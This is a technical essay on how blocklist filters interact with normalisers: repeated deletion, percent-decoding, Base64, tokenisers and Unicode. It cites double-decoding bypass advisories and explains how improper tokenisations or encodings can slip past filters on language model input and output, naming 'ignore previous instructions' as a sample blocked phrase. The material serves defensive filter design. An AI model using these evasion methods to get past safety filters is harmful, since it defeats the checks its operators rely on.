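A transducer needs only three states to perform a single removal pass, because it only has to hold back a "c" or "ca" until later input completes the word or rules it out. If the blocked set is regular, the set of inputs that one pass turns into blocked strings is therefore also regular. The same is true for any fixed number of passes.

Now let N repeat the deletion until nothing changes, and let B contain only the empty string, as on a site that refuses empty messages. The pullback is the set of texts that N deletes completely. The text cᵐ(at)ⁿ consists of m copies of "c" followed by n copies of "at". If m and n are both at least 1, it contains exactly one "cat", where the two parts meet. Deleting it leaves cᵐ⁻¹(at)ⁿ⁻¹, so repeated deletion empties the text exactly when m = n.

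If the pullback were regular, its intersection with the regular set of all texts cᵐ(at)ⁿ would be regular too. That intersection is

{ cⁿ(at)ⁿ : n ≥ 0 }.

Like the set of sorted strings bⁿuⁿ of dots and umlauts, this set is not regular, because no fixed number of states can count arbitrarily many c's. The pullback is therefore not regular either.

An ordinary blocklist has the same problem. Suppose the filter blocks texts that contain "spam" after the deletions. A text with cᵐ(at)ⁿ between "sp" and "am" becomes "spam" if m = n. Otherwise letters remain in the middle and the filter allows the text. The proof also works for `../` and `<script>` if each is split after its first character.

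Some blocked sets still have regular pullbacks. If B contains the texts with "cat" in them, for example, the pullback is empty.

### Adding a stack

A program can do all the deletions in one pass if it has a stack, a list that it changes only at one end. It puts each character it reads on the stack, unless the character is a "t" and the top of the stack is "ca". In that case, it removes the "ca" and drops the "t". After the last character, the stack contains N(x).

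The stack method takes time proportional to the length of the text, because each character enters and leaves the stack at most once. Repeated passes can be much slower. For example, when n is one million, cⁿ(at)ⁿ has three million letters and needs a million passes, which read about 1.5 trillion characters in total.

The program can run the blocklist automaton at the same time. With each character on the stack, it stores the state the automaton reached after reading that character. After removing characters, it continues from the state stored with the new top character. On "spccatatam", the automaton for "spam" is in q2 after "sp" and falls back to q0 on the first "c". The removal triggered by the second "t" leaves "sp" on the stack and returns the automaton to q2. The final "am" completes the match.

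A finite automaton with a stack is a pushdown automaton, and pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages. So for every regular blocked set, the set of inputs that this sanitiser maps into it is context-free.

In the theory of string rewriting, this replacement rule is written cat → ε. A set of rules is confluent if the final result doesn't depend on the order of the replacements. The rule for "cat" is confluent because two occurrences of "cat" can't overlap, so deleting one leaves the others intact. The rule aba → ε is not confluent. The string "ababa" contains two overlapping occurrences of "aba", and deleting the first leaves "ba", while deleting the second leaves "ab".

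Several rules can also interfere with each other. MITRE lists a program that removed `..` and `//` from `/.//..//////././` and produced `/.././`, which contains `..` again. Removing `..` first gives this result, while removing `//` first gives `//./`.

The stack method works for any finite, confluent set of rules if each rule replaces a string with a shorter string of at most one character. The rules for percent-decoding on the web have this form.

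### Percent-decoding

A web address can represent any byte with a three-character code, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. For example, `%33` stands for the digit 3, `%61` for the letter a, and `%25` for the percent sign. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browsers follow, defines one decoding pass. The decoder reads the bytes from left to right, replaces each code with the byte it represents, and copies everything else, including percent signs not followed by two hexadecimal digits. It doesn't reread its own output, so `%2561` becomes `%61`, not "a".

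A transducer for one decoding pass needs a state for each string it can hold back, which is either empty, a percent sign, or a percent sign and one hexadecimal digit. If the text ends while the transducer is holding something back, it writes that out unchanged. There are 22 hexadecimal digits if capitals and small letters count separately, which makes 1 + 1 + 22 = 24 states. If an automaton with n states recognises the blocked set, then the pullback, the set of inputs that one pass decodes into blocked text, needs at most 24n states.

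Now let N repeat the pass until the text stops changing. This always ends, because every replacement shortens the text. In a text of m percent signs followed by n threes, with m at least 1 and n at least 2, only the last percent sign is directly followed by two digits. A pass therefore turns that `%33` into `3`, leaving m − 1 percent signs and n − 1 threes. For example, repeated decoding turns `%%%3333` into `%%333`, then `%33`, then `3`.

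The process stops when no percent sign or fewer than two threes remain. The result is a single "3" exactly when n = m + 1. If there are more threes, more than one remains, and if there are fewer, at least one percent sign remains.

Let B contain only the string "3". Intersecting its pullback with the regular set of all texts of this shape gives

{ %ᵐ3ᵐ⁺¹ : m ≥ 0 },

which is not regular, because an automaton would again have to keep count, this time of the percent signs. The pullback of B is therefore not regular.

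The most common form of nested encoding re-encodes only the percent sign, and a finite automaton can handle it. The strings `%61`, `%2561`, `%252561` and so on all become "a" when decoded repeatedly, and the regular expression `%(25)*61` matches them all. Finite automata stop sufficing when the digits of an escape can themselves be the result of decoding.

Many decoders handle such texts differently. *net/url* (xstevens, 2021), a bug report for the programming language Go, gives the example `%%32%65`. Python decodes it to `%2e`, which a second pass turns into a full stop. Go returns an error because the first percent sign is not followed by two digits.

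A strict decoder like Go's rejects `%%33`, but repeating it until nothing changes still leads outside the regular languages. The texts `%(25)ᵃ%(25)ᵇ333` are an example, where a and b count the repetitions of "25". While both counts are positive, each pass lowers both by one. If a is greater than b, the second escape decodes to a digit that later becomes part of the first escape, and the text ends up as "3". Otherwise two percent signs end up next to each other and the decoder reports an error. An automaton would have to compare two unbounded counts to predict the outcome.

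### Double decoding in real software

MITRE's *CWE-174* covers programs that decode the same input twice, so that a check between the two steps runs on half-decoded text. In one example, a filter removed slashes but missed `%252F`, a slash encoded twice. In another, an attacker used `%2527` to get a quotation mark into a database command.

The Internet standard *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005) forbids decoding the same string more than once. Decoding twice can also corrupt harmless data. If a file is named "%41", its address contains `%2541`, which two decoding passes turn into "A".

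Astro, a framework for building websites, has had to fix the same vulnerability three times. Its sites can use middleware, code that receives each request first, to block unauthorised visitors from pages such as `/admin`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64765* (2025), the middleware checked the path as the visitor had sent it, while the router, which selects the page, decoded it. A visitor could therefore reach the page with `/%61dmin`. The first fix decoded the path once before the check, but OSV's *GHSA-whqg-ppgf-wp8c* reports that `/%2561dmin` still got through. The advisory proposes decoding once and rejecting any path that still contains an escape.

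Astro started refusing double-encoded paths, but this broke Sanity Studio, an editing tool that legitimately produces them. Astro therefore switched to repeated decoding in version 6.4.7. The loop stopped after ten rounds and passed the path to the middleware, even if it was only partly decoded. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59731* (2026) describes how a visitor could get past the middleware's check by adding enough layers of encoding, because the router decoded the path once more.

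Miggo's *Astro 6.4.7 Authorization Bypass via Decode Iteration Limit* traces this layer by layer. Astro fully decoded an "a" that had been encoded up to eleven times. With twelve layers, the middleware received `/%61dmin` and allowed it, and the router then opened `/admin`. The attack worked only on sites that checked the path and then passed the address back to Astro for routing. Miggo doesn't consider the limit itself a mistake, since Astro could have refused any path that reached it. GitLab lists version 6.4.8 as the fix.

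Miggo's proposed fix still returns a half-decoded path if decoding fails partway, for example on a stray percent sign. This is safe only if every later decoder fails on the same text, but Go and Python handle `%%32%65` differently.

Both decoding steps can even be inside one function. NVD's *CVE-2026-75899*, published in August 2026, concerns fast-uri, a library that decoded a host name while parsing an address and again while reassembling the address. A doubly encoded name could become the address of the server's own machine. Docker's *CVE-2026-75899* adds that the fix for an earlier vulnerability had introduced the second decoding step.

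### Limited passes and several decoders

With at most k passes of percent-decoding, the pullback is regular, but the upper bound on the number of states grows to 24ᵏ × n. Astro's case has eleven passes, and 24¹¹ is about 1.5 quadrillion. The smallest automaton may have far fewer states than this bound, but an engineer has to build it to find out. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that one can use continuity to prove that a result stays within a class of languages without computing the composed machine, which can become very large.

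A filter may also try several decoders in any order. With three decoders and up to four layers, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 possible sequences, including the one that decodes nothing. If each decoder has a regular pullback, so does each sequence, and the union of the 121 pullbacks is regular. This argument fails without a limit on the number of layers, because a union of infinitely many regular sets can be any set of strings.

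Some operations can be repeated without limit and still need only a finite-state transducer. For example, replacing two spaces with one until nothing changes has the same result as replacing each run of spaces with a single space, which a two-state transducer can do.

### Which decoders keep the pullback regular

Letter substitutions, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, are string homomorphisms, so they need no extra states. Reversing the text also keeps the language regular, because we can reverse every transition of the automaton and swap its start and accepting states. The new automaton is usually nondeterministic, and a deterministic version can be much larger. For example, a deterministic automaton needs 12 states to check whether the tenth character of a text is an "a", but 1,024 to check the tenth from the end. Checking reversed text also causes false alarms,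 because a filter that blocks "spam" would then flag "maps".

Base64 writes three bytes as four printable characters, each of which stands for six bits. If the start and end of the encoded segment are known, a transducer can decode it by storing the bits that don't yet make up a full byte. This takes 1 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 85 states, plus a few for the padding at the end.

Even without knowing where the segment begins, a filter can search for a particular word. The encoding of "spam" depends on where the word falls within the groups of three bytes, which gives three patterns:

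- `c3Bhb[Q-Za-f]`
- `[HXn3]NwYW[0-3]`
- `[BFJNRVZdhlptx159]zcGFt`

Each pattern matches 16 strings because four of the bits belong to neighbouring bytes, so 48 six-character strings cover the word in lowercase. The filter has to check for these strings before it folds case, since uppercase and lowercase letters stand for different bits in Base64.

Decoding Base64 until nothing changes isn't a sensible normalisation step, because a lot of ordinary text is valid Base64. The word "spam", for example, decodes to the bytes B2 96 A6, so a filter that checked only the fully decoded text would miss it. The filter has to check the text at every layer, including the original.

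The pullback through decompression is regular for some formats but not for others. In run-length encoding, `12a` stands for twelve a's, so a short input can have an enormous output. The pullback is still regular, however large the numbers are. The proof uses the effect of a string on the blocklist automaton, meaning the function from starting state to final state, as in the construction for sorting marks. Let f be the effect of one "a" and g the effect of m copies, where m is the number read so far. If the next digit is d, the number becomes 10m + d, and the new effect is g applied ten times followed by f applied d times. There are only finitely many effects, so an automaton can store the current one for each letter and check `999999999a` without expanding it.

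Formats that copy earlier output are harder. One simple format has the letters a and b and an instruction `<D>`, which copies the character D places back from the end. Suppose B is the set of texts that end in "a". Two different strings of the same length differ at some distance D from the end, so if `<D>` is added to both, one decoded text ends in "a" and the other in "b". An automaton that recognises the pullback of B therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2ᵐ strings of length m. Since m has no limit, the pullback is not regular.

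DEFLATE, the compression method used in zip and gzip files, copies from at most 32,768 bytes back. With the same limit, the simple format has a regular pullback, but an automaton that recognises encoded inputs whose decoded text ends in "a" still needs at least 2³²⁷⁶⁸ states.

| Operation | Regular pullback for every regular blocked set? | States for a blocked set with n states |
|---|---|---|
| Letter substitution | yes | at most n |
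| Deleting "cat", one pass | yes | at most 3n |
| Percent-decoding, k passes | yes | at most 24ᵏ × n |
| Base64, known segment | yes | about 85n |
| Reversal | yes | up to 2ⁿ |
| Run-length expansion | yes | finite, but can be very large |
| Deleting "cat" until stable | no | needs a stack |
| Percent-decoding until stable | no | needs a stack |
| Copying from any distance back | no | no finite number is enough |

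### Length limits and the size of the machine

Every real filter limits the length of its input, and every finite set of strings is regular. In theory, then, a finite automaton exists for each operation in the table, but it can be far too large to build.

With a limit of 300 characters, a finite automaton can recognise the texts that repeated deletion of "cat" leaves empty, but it needs more than 10³⁰ states. Such a text can begin with 100 pieces, each either "c" or "ca". Each "c" still needs "at" and each "ca" still needs "t", and these missing parts have to arrive in reverse order. Each beginning therefore has its own ending, which brings the text to exactly 300 characters and doesn't work for any other beginning. The automaton needs a different state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ beginnings, while a program with a stack only needs room for 300 characters.

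### Choosing a remedy

An automaton with four states can refuse any text that contains "cat", so nested copies can't get through. MITRE recommends going further and accepting only input that fits a strict description of what is allowed. But refusal can also block legitimate input. A rule against "cat" blocks "concatenate", and Astro's rule against double encoding blocked a legitimate tool. Deleting "cat" also damages "concatenate", leaving "conenate".

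If the rest of the text has to get through, the sanitiser can replace each "cat" with a mark such as ■. Then "ccatat" becomes "c■at", and one pass is enough because the mark keeps the outer letters apart. This also stops a sender from using the sanitiser to assemble a different forbidden word, such as "spam" from "spcatam".

A limit on the number of passes suits data that honest senders rarely encode more than once or twice. The filter should refuse texts that are still changing at the limit. The pullback of this rule is also regular, because the rule depends only on whether the text still contains an escape after k passes. Refusing these texts may occasionally block a legitimate address, but it prevents a later program from finishing the decoding after the check.

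The remaining option is to run the decoder on a copy of the text and match the output. For repeated removal of "cat" and for WHATWG's percent-decoding, a stack gives exact results at any depth in time proportional to the text's length. Decompression also needs a limit on the output, because a small file can expand enormously.

The regression check still works without a raw-text automaton, as it did for sorted marks, because the possible outputs of repeated deletion are the texts that do not contain "cat", and these form a regular set. If the old and new filters use different decoders, an engineer may have no general method for the check, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of pushdown automata whether they accept a common text.

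## From characters to the tokens of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are numbered pieces of text such as words, parts of words or single bytes. A tokeniser converts text into tokens, and detokenisation converts the model's output back into text by joining the text of each token. Detokenisation is a string homomorphism, so an engineer can convert a text filter into a token filter without adding states. The token filter finds a blocked word however the tokens divide it.

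### Tokenising and detokenising

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a popular method, starts with one token for each of the 256 possible byte values. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of texts, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. To tokenise a new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

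*Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four merges, in this order: a + a, aa + a, a + b, b + b. The text "aaabb" becomes the two tokens aaa and bb. Swapping the second and third merges splits the same text into aa, ab and b.

Tokenisation is not a homomorphism, because tokenising two strings separately and joining the results can give a different sequence from tokenising the joined string. For example, GPT-3's tokeniser turns "[" into token 58 and "]" into token 60, but "[]" into the single token 21737. Detokenisation is a homomorphism, because each token stands for the same string whatever tokens surround it. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves both facts for every tokeniser that cuts text into pieces, including those that choose the cuts at random.

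### One text, many token sequences

GPT-2's tokeniser turns "aaaa" into the single token 24794. The vocabulary also has tokens for "a" (64), "aa" (7252) and "aaa" (46071), so the sequences [46071, 64] and [7252, 7252] spell the same text. In total, eight sequences spell "aaaa", because the text can be split or left unsplit at each of the three gaps between letters. Geng and colleagues call the sequence the tokeniser produces the proper tokenisation and the other seven improper. Other researchers use the terms canonical and non-canonical.

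A user who can send only text can't choose the tokens, but a program that sends token numbers directly can. Models also produce improper tokenisations. In *Validating Large Language Models with RELM*, Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2023) found them in about 3% of the texts that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, and in 2% of those from the larger GPT-2 XL.

Models can often read such sequences too. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested models on tokenisations that never occurred in their training. Stronger models tended to cope better, and performance fell as the tokenisation moved further from the proper one. Some unusual tokenisations improved results. Splitting text into single characters raised performance on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%. *Language Models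 are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports large differences in robustness between languages, models and tasks, and concludes that robustness doesn't simply follow from a model's general ability. A filter that covers only proper tokenisations may therefore miss sequences that the model behind it can read.

### The token filter

Let M be the automaton for blocked text, and write text(t) for the text of token t. The construction for homomorphisms gives the token filter the transition function

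δ′(q, t) = δ*(q, text(t)).

Suppose that a vocabulary contains the tokens in the top row below. The five-state filter for "spam" then moves as follows:

| State | on "sp" | on "am" | on "spa" | on "ms" | on "spamming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (nothing) | q2 | q0 | q3 | q1 | q4 |
| q1 (s) | q2 | q0 | q3 | q1 | q4 |
| q2 (sp) | q2 | q4 | q3 | q1 | q4 |
| q3 (spa) | q2 | q0 | q3 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 (spam found) | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

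A list of all the token sequences that spell exactly "spam" would miss "spa" followed by "ms", because the last token runs past the end of the word. The automaton goes from q3 to q4 on "ms", just as the "kiss" automaton did on the ligature of s and t.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, this table has 5 × 50,257 = 251,285 entries. Kuchnik and colleagues build such tables by starting at each state of the character automaton, following the text of each token, and adding a "shortcut" to the state where that text ends. This takes time at most proportional to the product of the number of states, the vocabulary size, and the length of the longest token. Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, reach the same result by composing the pattern with a transducer from characters to tokens. They prove that the resulting automaton is already deterministic, so it doesn't need a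 conversion that could make it exponentially larger.

Some tokenisers, such as those of LLaMA and T5, store the space before a word as part of the word's first token, so "Hello World" becomes " Hello" and " World". Detokenisation then removes the space at the beginning of the text. Geng and colleagues point out that this breaks the homomorphism, because the text of " Hello" depends on whether the token comes first. A filter can correct for this with one extra state, a new start state that reads the first token without its leading space.

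### When only the proper tokenisation should count

In guided generation, software makes a model's output match a pattern, such as a date format, by ruling out every token that would break the pattern. Cognetta and Okazaki give the example of the pattern "abaab" and a vocabulary with the tokens a, b, ab and aba. A tokeniser that always takes the longest token that fits produces aba followed by ab. The ordinary token automaton also accepts several other sequences, such as ab, a, ab, which could steer the model into tokenisations it rarely saw in training. The engineer may therefore want to allow only the sequence the tokeniser produces.

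This requires intersecting the token automaton with the set of all proper tokenisations. Geng and colleagues left open whether that set is regular for BPE. Their test for a proper tokenisation splits the tokens back into bytes, tokenises them again and compares the results, which takes several passes over the text. Two papers from earlier the same year had already settled the question. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe, 2024) constructs finite automata that recognise exactly the proper BPE tokenisations. Cognetta and Okazaki show that a finite-state transducer can perform BPE, even though BPE doesn't merge from left to right, and that the automaton for a given pattern can be built in polynomial time.

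The second result also allows conversion from tokens back to text. If a blocklist is a regular set of token sequences, its pullback under the tokeniser is a regular set of texts. A team that switches to a model with a different vocabulary can therefore recover the texts its old blocklist covered and convert them to the new tokens.

For a safety filter, covering all tokenisations is usually the better choice. An interface that accepts token numbers could also reject improper sequences, since programs that use the standard tokeniser never send them. Applying the same rule to outputs would reject about one in 33 of GPT-2's unprompted texts, most of them presumably harmless.

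### Characters split across tokens

The Chinese character 你 ("you") consists of the bytes E4 BD A0 in UTF-8. GPT-2 represents it with two tokens, 19526 for E4 BD and 254 for A0, and neither token decodes to a character by itself. Detokenisation is therefore not a homomorphism into character strings, though it is one into byte strings.

A filter that matches 你 byte by byte needs four states, one for each number of bytes matched so far, from zero to three. In the token version, token 19526 holds the first two bytes and leads from the first state to the third, and token 254 holds the last byte and leads from there to the final state. The filter never needs to identify a character from only some of its bytes.

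The route from a model's output to the text that a case-folding filter checks now has three steps:

tokens → bytes → characters → folded text.

The engineer pulls the blocked set back through the conversions in reverse order, from folded text to characters, then to bytes, then to tokens. The automaton for "kiss" has five states on folded text and five on characters. On bytes it needs nine more to record unfinished characters: two each for the Kelvin sign, the capital ẞ and the st ligatures, one for ß, and two for the long s, because a long s leads to different states after "ki" and after "kis". The step from bytes to tokens adds no states, so the complete filter has 14. It finds "kiss" in any capitalisation, with any of the special letters and in any tokenisation.

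This count assumes that malformed bytes turn into the replacement character �, which breaks a match. Malformed bytes can't be ruled out, because Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with a token that isn't valid UTF-8 can produce invalid sequences. They list three ways software can handle invalid input: stop with an error, drop the invalid part, or replace it. If a model outputs a stray byte between "s" and "pam", a program that replaces it displays "s�pam" and one that drops it displays "spam". The filter therefore has to follow the same rule as the program that displays the text.

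### Searching for what a model might write

A token automaton can also help find texts that a model is likely to produce. Kuchnik and colleagues built a system for this called ReLM. The user writes a regular expression, and ReLM converts it into a token automaton, then searches the automaton for matching texts using the model's probabilities. It can return the most probable matches first or draw them at random.

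In one test, ReLM looked for web addresses that GPT-2 XL had memorised from its training data. It found valid addresses 15 times as fast as the best of several random-sampling setups, partly because it never tried the same address twice. In another test, the researchers took passages containing one of six insults from a collection of training texts, gave the model the words before the insult, and checked whether it could produce the insult as a continuation. Allowing all tokenisations and one changed character produced 2.5 times as many successes per passage as requiring exact spelling and proper tokenisation. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but in a related test without prompts, most of the additional matches came from allowing a changed character.

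The choice of tokenisations can also change a test's result. Kuchnik and colleagues measured whether GPT-2 XL associated men and women with different fields of study in sentences such as "The woman was trained in art". With only proper tokenisations and a fixed beginning, the difference between the sexes had a p-value of about 10⁻²²⁹. With all tokenisations and no fixed beginning, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸, and "art" dominated for both sexes. The model had produced one improper tokenisation of "trained" ten times as often as the proper one, and it tended to continue with words that begin with "art", such as "artificial".

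### The probability of a normalised text

ReLM finds individual texts, but a safety team may want to know how likely a model is to write a forbidden phrase in any spelling. If p(x) is the probability that the model produces the raw text x, then the probability that its output has the normal form y is

P(y) = Σ p(x), summed over all x with N(x) = y.

The sum runs over the pullback of the set that contains only y. In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) treat the result as a new language model that produces normalised text, without retraining the original. It is easy to sample from the new model by sampling from the original and normalising the outputs. But if the phrase appears once in a million outputs, estimating its probability takes millions of samples, so it is useful to be able to compute the sum.

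Language models generate text from left to right, so the basic quantity is the probability that the output begins with a given string. Take a normaliser that lower-cases English letters and the target "ab". Infinitely many raw texts have a lowercase form that begins with "ab", but every one of them begins with AB, Ab, aB or ab. Writing p→(x) for the probability that the original model's output begins with x, the answer is

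p→(AB) + p→(Ab) + p→(aB) + p→(ab).

Each term is a product of next-symbol probabilities, which the original model supplies.

It gets harder if later characters can change the normal form of earlier ones. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use a rule from George Orwell's Newspeak that replaces "bad" with "ungood". Suppose the target is "ba". A raw text that begins with "bat" counts, whatever follows, and so does one that begins with "ba" and any other letter except d. The text "ba" itself also counts, but only if it ends there, because a d could still follow. The probability is therefore

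p(ba) + the sum of p→(bac) over all characters c other than d.

The quotient is the set of prefixes for which every continuation counts, and the remainder is the set of strings that count only if the text ends there. Both sets are as small as possible, so no text is counted twice.

Case folding has an empty remainder because the text after a character can't change how that character folds. For the target "kiss", the quotient on characters consists of the 138 strings that a correct handwritten pattern has to list. The probability that a model's folded output begins with "kiss" is therefore a sum of 138 terms, but the probability that it contains "kiss" anywhere is a sum of infinitely many, because any text can come before the word.

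### When the sum is finite

The exact algorithm tries raw strings in order of length. If every continuation of a string counts, the algorithm puts the string in the quotient and doesn't extend it. Otherwise, it puts the string in the remainder if the string itself counts, and it extends the string by each character that can still lead to a match. The search ends if both sets are finite.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues prove that this always happens when each additional input character adds at least one character to the output and leaves the existing output unchanged. Case folding meets this condition, as does converting ordinary tokens into bytes. They also give a more general condition on the transducer that is sufficient but not necessary. Under this condition, the transducer has no loop that reads characters without writing any, and from every state, a limited number of further steps leads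 to a state where either any continuation is possible or only finitely many are.

Two common normalisation steps fail because they make the quotient or the remainder infinite. If the normaliser deletes zero-width spaces, a model can put any number of them between a and b, and each number adds another prefix to the quotient for "ab". Lower-casing Greek fails because of the final sigma. For the target "φως", "ΦΩΣ" followed by any number of full stops counts only if the text ends there, so the remainder is infinite. In research on reading, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) encounter similar sums in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*. There, "Hale cited Levy" should count as the same three words however many spaces separate them.

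In such cases, and whenever the sets are finite but very large, the approximate algorithm sorts the candidates by probability at each step and discards the least likely, up to a share τ of their total probability. Any string it finds is correct, so the result is a lower bound. This is the wrong kind of bound for a safety estimate because it can understate the risk.

### How well the approximation works

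The main experiment converted token models into models that write bytes. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used the first ten paragraphs of a set of Wikipedia articles, 7,684 bytes in all, and compared each setting with a slow reference run. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Share discarded per step (τ) | Average number of prefixes | Divergence from the reference | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
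| 0.1 | 62 | 0.038 | 76.5 |
| 0.01 | 439 | 0.0059 | 25.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,536 | 0.0015 | 6.5 |
| 0.0001 | 7,800 | 0.000036 | 1.0 |
| 0.00001 (reference) | 35,768 | – | 0.19 |

The divergence is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. The prefix counts come from the first paragraph only, and the other figures from the seven paragraphs that the reference run completed. When it discarded nothing, the method agreed with an earlier exact method to within 0.0000034 on each probability, though only for the first ten bytes.

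For τ from 0.1 down to 0.001, Llama 3.1, a newer model with eight billion parameters, diverged less from its reference run than GPT-2 Large did from its own. At τ = 0.001, its divergence was 0.0005 and its speed was 15.7 bytes per second. At τ = 0.0003, GPT-2 Large diverged less. A second transducer, which divides English into words by the rules of the Penn Treebank, has 479 states, compared with 75,723 for GPT-2's tokens, but it was slower because its rules depend on later characters. For example, a comma is a separate word unless a digit follows. The quotients for this transducer are infinite, so only the approximate algorithm can handle it.

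The experiments did not include a safety normaliser, and the approximation may be less accurate for disguised phrases. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues warn that it gets worse when the probability is spread over many raw strings, as it was when they converted DNA into amino acids. The probability of a phrase with thousands of rare spellings is spread in the same way, and the algorithm discards the rarest first. At these speeds, the method is better suited to auditing a model on selected phrases than to checking every answer from a busy service.

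### Filtering text while the model writes it

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter has to work on unfinished text. The simplest approach, decoding and checking each token separately, fails for 你, because its two tokens each decode to a replacement character and only give the correct character when decoded together. Firestone and colleagues traced this mistake through four programs that run language models. A user reported it in Hugging Face's TGI in 2023, and vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had similar problems.

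A byte-level automaton avoids the mistake if it keeps its state from one token to the next. A program that normalises the text first has to hold some of it back, because later characters can change the result:

| Step | What may have to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Case folding | nothing | – |
| UTF-8 decoding | an unfinished character | at most three bytes are held |
| Percent-decoding, one pass | a percent sign | at most two more characters |
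| Greek lower-casing | a Σ after a letter | until a character that isn't case-ignorable; no limit |
| NFC | a letter and its accents | until a starter that can't merge with them; no limit |
| Deleting "cat" until stable | a "c" or "ca" | until later letters complete it or rule it out; no limit |

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call a function prefix monotone if adding to the end of its input can only add to the end of its output. They prove that these are exactly the functions whose remainder is empty for every target. Case folding is prefix monotone, but NFC isn't, because it leaves "e" unchanged on its own but turns "e" followed by an acute accent into "é". A program that had already output the "e" would have to retract it.

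The split between quotient and remainder also determines when a streaming filter can stop the model. The filter can stop the model at once if every continuation of the text so far is blocked, as when the "kiss" automaton reaches its last state. When the text would be blocked only if it ended there, as with "ΦΩΣ", the filter has to wait to see whether more text follows.

Even if the service stops the model as soon as a match is complete, the reader has already seen the beginning of it. When the model writes the m of "spam", for example, "spa" is already on the screen. The service can prevent this by delaying any text that might still become a match. In state q3, it holds back the three characters "spa". If an s follows, it releases them and holds only the new s. The phrase "ignore previous instructions" requires holding up to 27 characters, a delay that a reader would hardly notice. If the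 filter also skips invisible characters, the model can extend the delay indefinitely by writing more of them, so the service must limit how many it accepts in a row.

Software that controls generation can also prevent the match. Before the model chooses each token, the software removes every token that would lead to the completed-match state. With the 14-state automaton, the model can't write "kiss" in any spelling that folds to it, however it divides the word into tokens. It can still write "k-i-s-s", which folds to itself and lies outside the pullback.

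## When the filter and the downstream reader understand text differently

A person reads "k-i-s-s" as "kiss", but a filter that blocks "kiss" lets it through. The automaton still matches its specified language exactly, but the filter doesn't treat the two spellings as equivalent.

### The agreement condition

Let R(x) be the meaning the downstream reader takes from the string x. If the reader is a program, R(x) is what the program does with x, including any decoding or rewriting of its own. A string is harmful if the filter should keep out its meaning, so the set H from the first section is the set of all harmful strings.

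Suppose the filter checks N(x) and, if N(x) isn't in B, passes on the original x. Nothing harmful gets through if both of these conditions hold:

- Coverage: B contains every harmful normal form, meaning every harmful string that N can produce.
- Agreement: R(x) = R(N(x)) for every string x.

To prove this, take any harmful string x. N(x) has the same meaning as x by agreement, so it is harmful too. N(x) is then in B by coverage, so the filter refuses x. If B also contains no harmless normal forms, the filter has no false alarms, because any x it refuses has the same meaning as N(x), which is harmful.

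For safety, it is enough that N(x) is harmful whenever x is, which is a weaker condition than agreement. Lower-casing turns "Polish" into "polish", which changes the meaning, but this doesn't affect a filter for "kiss". If B contains only harmful normal forms, the weaker condition is also necessary, because a harmful x with a harmless N(x) gets through. Adding N(x) to B closes this gap, but the filter then refuses every harmless text with the same normal form.

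Exactness doesn't guarantee either condition. It means that the raw automaton accepts N⁻¹(B), which is defined without reference to R. This is why the exact filter for "suçon" in the first section was adequate for a text editor but not for a browser.

When the reader is a program with known rules, an engineer can sometimes check the weaker condition automatically. Suppose the program rewrites its input with a function P and then does something harmful if the result is in a set D. If D is regular and P has regular pullbacks, then the set of harmful inputs, H = P⁻¹(D), is regular. If N⁻¹(B) is also regular, so is the set of harmful strings that the filter lets through. As in the regression check, any path to an accepting state gives a harmful text that gets past the filter.

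The difficulty is knowing how later software will change the text. In *Is Unicode Safe?*, jefftk describes a program that escapes user input for a database and then converts full-width characters to ordinary ones. The conversion should come first, but in software with many layers the programmer may not know that it happens.

The Unicode Standard supports agreement between a filter and a downstream reader only for canonically equivalent strings, such as Ç stored as one character or as C followed by a combining cedilla. According to the Unicode Consortium, no program may assume that another program will treat such strings differently. Ideally, every program would interpret them identically, with reasonable exceptions such as a mode that shows the hidden structure of a text. Replacing characters with compatibility equivalents, as NFKC and NFKD do, counts as changing the interpretation, as does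 deleting characters that a program can't interpret.

### Checking too early

A program can have the right normaliser and the right blocklist but use them in the wrong order. MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that validate their input before normalising it. In its example, a program accepts any file path that starts with `/safe_dir/`, then resolves it. The input `/safe_dir/../` passes the check, but `..` stands for the parent folder, so the path resolves to `/`, the top of the file system.

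This program hasn't normalised anything when it runs the check, so N(x) = x and agreement holds trivially. Coverage fails because the programmer wrote the rule for resolved paths but applied it to unresolved ones. The corrected program resolves the path, checks the result, and returns that same result. In general, MITRE advises decoding and canonicalising input before validating it, and never decoding it twice.

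In an OpenSSF example, a program searches the raw text for suspicious paths and normalises it only later, when writing an alarm to its log. The search therefore misses the one dot leader (U+2024), which looks like a full stop and becomes one under NFKC but not under NFC.

Normalising first doesn't help if the program changes the text again after the check. *IDS11-J. Perform any string modifications before validation*, a rule from the Software Engineering Institute's coding standard for Java, shows a program that applies NFKC, checks for `<script>`, and then deletes noncharacters, which are code points that Unicode sets aside for internal use. A noncharacter inside the tag hides it from the check, and deleting the noncharacter restores the tag.

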